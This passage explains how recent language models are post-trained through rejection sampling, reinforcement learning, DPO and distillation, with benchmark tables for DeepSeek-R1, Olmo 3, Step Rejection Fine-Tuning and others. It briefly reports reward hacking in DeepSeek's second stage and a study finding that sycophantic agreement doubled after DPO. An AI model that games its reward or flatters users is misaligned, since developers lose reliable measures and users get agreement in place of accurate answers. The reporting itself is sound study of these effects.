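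A stricter filter could also make the model worse. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade other answers containing code for correctness and style, and kept only the answers with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta solved this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Any version of expert iteration that drops prompts without a good enough answer could have similar losses.

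In the early rounds, Meta also read the data, noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and removed or rebalanced the examples that contained them.

### Selection between two stages of reinforcement learning

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used selection to carry the results of reinforcement learning into a fresh model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model using GRPO and automatic checks, without any SFT. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages:

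1. It selected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them, and finetuned the pretrained model on several thousand.
2. It trained this model with reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning problems.
3. It sampled several solutions per problem from the result and kept the correct ones, except those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This left about 600,000.
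4. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and finetuned the pretrained model again on the whole set.
5. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and safety as well as automatic checks.

The table gives scores after each training stage, in per cent.

| Benchmark | First SFT | First reinforcement learning | SFT on selected samples | Second reinforcement learning |
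|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model in the third column is the most informative about filtered finetuning. It was trained again from the pretrained weights, yet it matched or nearly matched the reinforcement-learning model on maths. Finetuning on selected answers can therefore transfer most of the gains from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the gains in code editing and chat to the additional data, so they are weak evidence about the effect of selection. The results also don't show whether restarting was better than continuing reinforcement learning, because the sequence doesn't include that comparison.

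Creating the finetuning data took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero. But this step depended on compute-intensive reinforcement learning to produce solutions worth selecting.

DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way as R1.

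*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a Tencent model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. After SFT and a first stage of reinforcement learning, Tencent sampled four reasoning traces for each question. It kept traces whose final answer passed the automatic reward used in reinforcement learning and whose reasoning a language model judged coherent and grounded in the image. It also favoured questions on which the retained traces agreed. This left about a million traces.

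Tencent then finetuned the clean pretrained checkpoint on a mix of these traces and examples that answer directly. It returned to that checkpoint because it expected further finetuning of the reinforcement-learning model to preserve that model's narrow range of answers. It then used reinforcement learning to turn the retrained model into two specialists, one for tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and one for tasks with right or wrong answers. Finally, it merged their weights to produce the released model.

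Tencent ran the selection and retraining only once and considered that sufficient. The final model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest model of similar size, but this score reflects the new data and every training stage. The preference for agreement may have excluded useful examples, because a hard question on which only one of four attempts succeeds can provide the most useful new example. Meta had already seen problems when a filter removed too many hard prompts.

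### Training on the good parts of failed attempts

Discarding every failed attempt by a coding agent wastes a lot of data. An attempt may take dozens of steps to inspect files, edit code and run tests, and most can be sensible even if the final repair fails. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the failed attempts but uses Claude 4 Sonnet to mark their harmful steps. These steps stay in the context during training, but the SFT loss skips them, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

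Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was finetuned on existing attempts by stronger agents and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Before finetuning, it solved 7.0% of them.

| Training attempts | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 failed, all steps | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, all steps | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% | 45.8% |
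| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps skipped in the failed ones | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Ordinary rejection-sampling finetuning gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and the step-level version gained 3.7. The 1.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 and disappears when the model gets seven attempts.

The step-level version also trained on twice as many attempts as ordinary rejection-sampling finetuning. The full dataset contained nearly 10,000 successes, so a run on all of them would have been a fairer comparison. In a separate test on failed attempts alone, skipping the harmful steps raised the score by 1.1 points, which supports the method more directly.

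The critic found only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand. When they also skipped the steps it marked in successful attempts, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, perhaps because some of those steps were useful.

This was a single round of distillation, since other models had written the attempts. But it shows an alternative to both approaches in the grid, because Slinko and colleagues used failures in training without lowering the probability of anything in them.

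### What DPO still adds

DPO remains a full stage in some recent recipes. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage. The table shows the scores for the 32-billion-parameter model in per cent. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the institute extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

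| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and chat, while reinforcement learning improved instruction following more than DPO did. Longer reinforcement learning then lowered the chat score to its level after SFT.

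Two other models wrote all the answers used for Olmo's DPO. For each prompt, the larger Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and nobody judged the individual pairs. Further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made Olmo worse, but DPO on pairs that contrasted such reasoning with the weaker model's made it better. This is unusually direct evidence from a release report that rejected answers can help after imitation has stopped working. The institute also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

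*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tests the rejection-sampling stage by removing it. The full recipe applied rejection-sampling finetuning and then DPO to a model that had been through an initial training stage. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 31.0% reached 42.8% with the full recipe and 37.1% without the rejection-sampling stage, so DPO alone achieved about half of the gain. DPO alone had only 7% fewer preference pairs than in the full recipe, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the difference. For a 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0%, removing the stage lowered the final score by only 0.8 points. Rejection-sampling finetuning may matter most when a model has a lot of room to improve, though results from two models on one subject can't establish this.

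A DPO stage can also introduce faults that don't show up in capability scores. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models agreed sycophantically with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs that contrasted a strong model's response with a weak model's raised the rate more than training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Developers who measured only the finished model would not know which stage to fix.

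### Reinforcement learning in 2026

The newest open recipes rely mostly on online reinforcement learning, usually after a short SFT stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. SFT teaches each expert the response format and how to call tools, and large-scale reinforcement learning then develops its abilities. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a general model with SFT and reinforcement learning, then applying more of both to produce twelve specialists.

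Both recipes then combine their specialists through on-policy distillation, as does *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists with SFT and GRPO, and used distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement-learning stage in its previous pipeline. The final model, or student, writes its own answers, and a specialist supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises

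$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is specialist i and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. Like expert iteration, this method uses fresh samples from the model in training. But it discards none of them, and it lowers the probability of tokens that the specialist considers unlikely. A filter gives one verdict on a whole answer, while a specialist provides a full distribution at every token.

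DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that can't be checked automatically, the model judges its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations, but the model may overlook its own mistakes.

Smaller changes to the sequence are still common. *Limite 1B* (2026), also from November, starts with distillation and one pass of DPO on a fixed dataset, then alternates reinforcement learning with SFT. SFT added new abilities but disturbed behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, so the developers averaged the weights from before and after SFT. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) groups open reasoning models into three types: SFT followed by reinforcement learning, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, and merged models. It mentions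 preference optimisation only as a variation.

The table lists the main recipes in order of report date. A round is one full pass through the selection or preference cycle, not a step within reinforcement learning.

| Model | Date | Judge | Rounds | Order of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Two reward models trained on human comparisons | 5 | SFT; repeated rejection-sampling finetuning, with PPO added after the fourth version |
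| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Reward model, people and code tests | 6 | In each round: reward model, rejection sampling, SFT, DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Automatic checks, a language model and reward models | 2 selections | SFT on R1-Zero samples; reinforcement learning; SFT on selected samples; reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Model size for DPO; automatic checks and a language model for reinforcement learning | 1 | SFT; DPO; reinforcement learning |
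| Qwen2.5-Coder with Step Rejection Fine-Tuning | April 2026 | Software tests and a language model | 1 | SFT on other agents' attempts, skipping harmful steps |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Automatic checks and the model itself | 1 | SFT and reinforcement learning for each specialist; on-policy distillation |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | July 2026 | Automatic rewards, a language model and agreement between samples | 1 | SFT; reinforcement learning; SFT on selected samples; reinforcement learning; merging |
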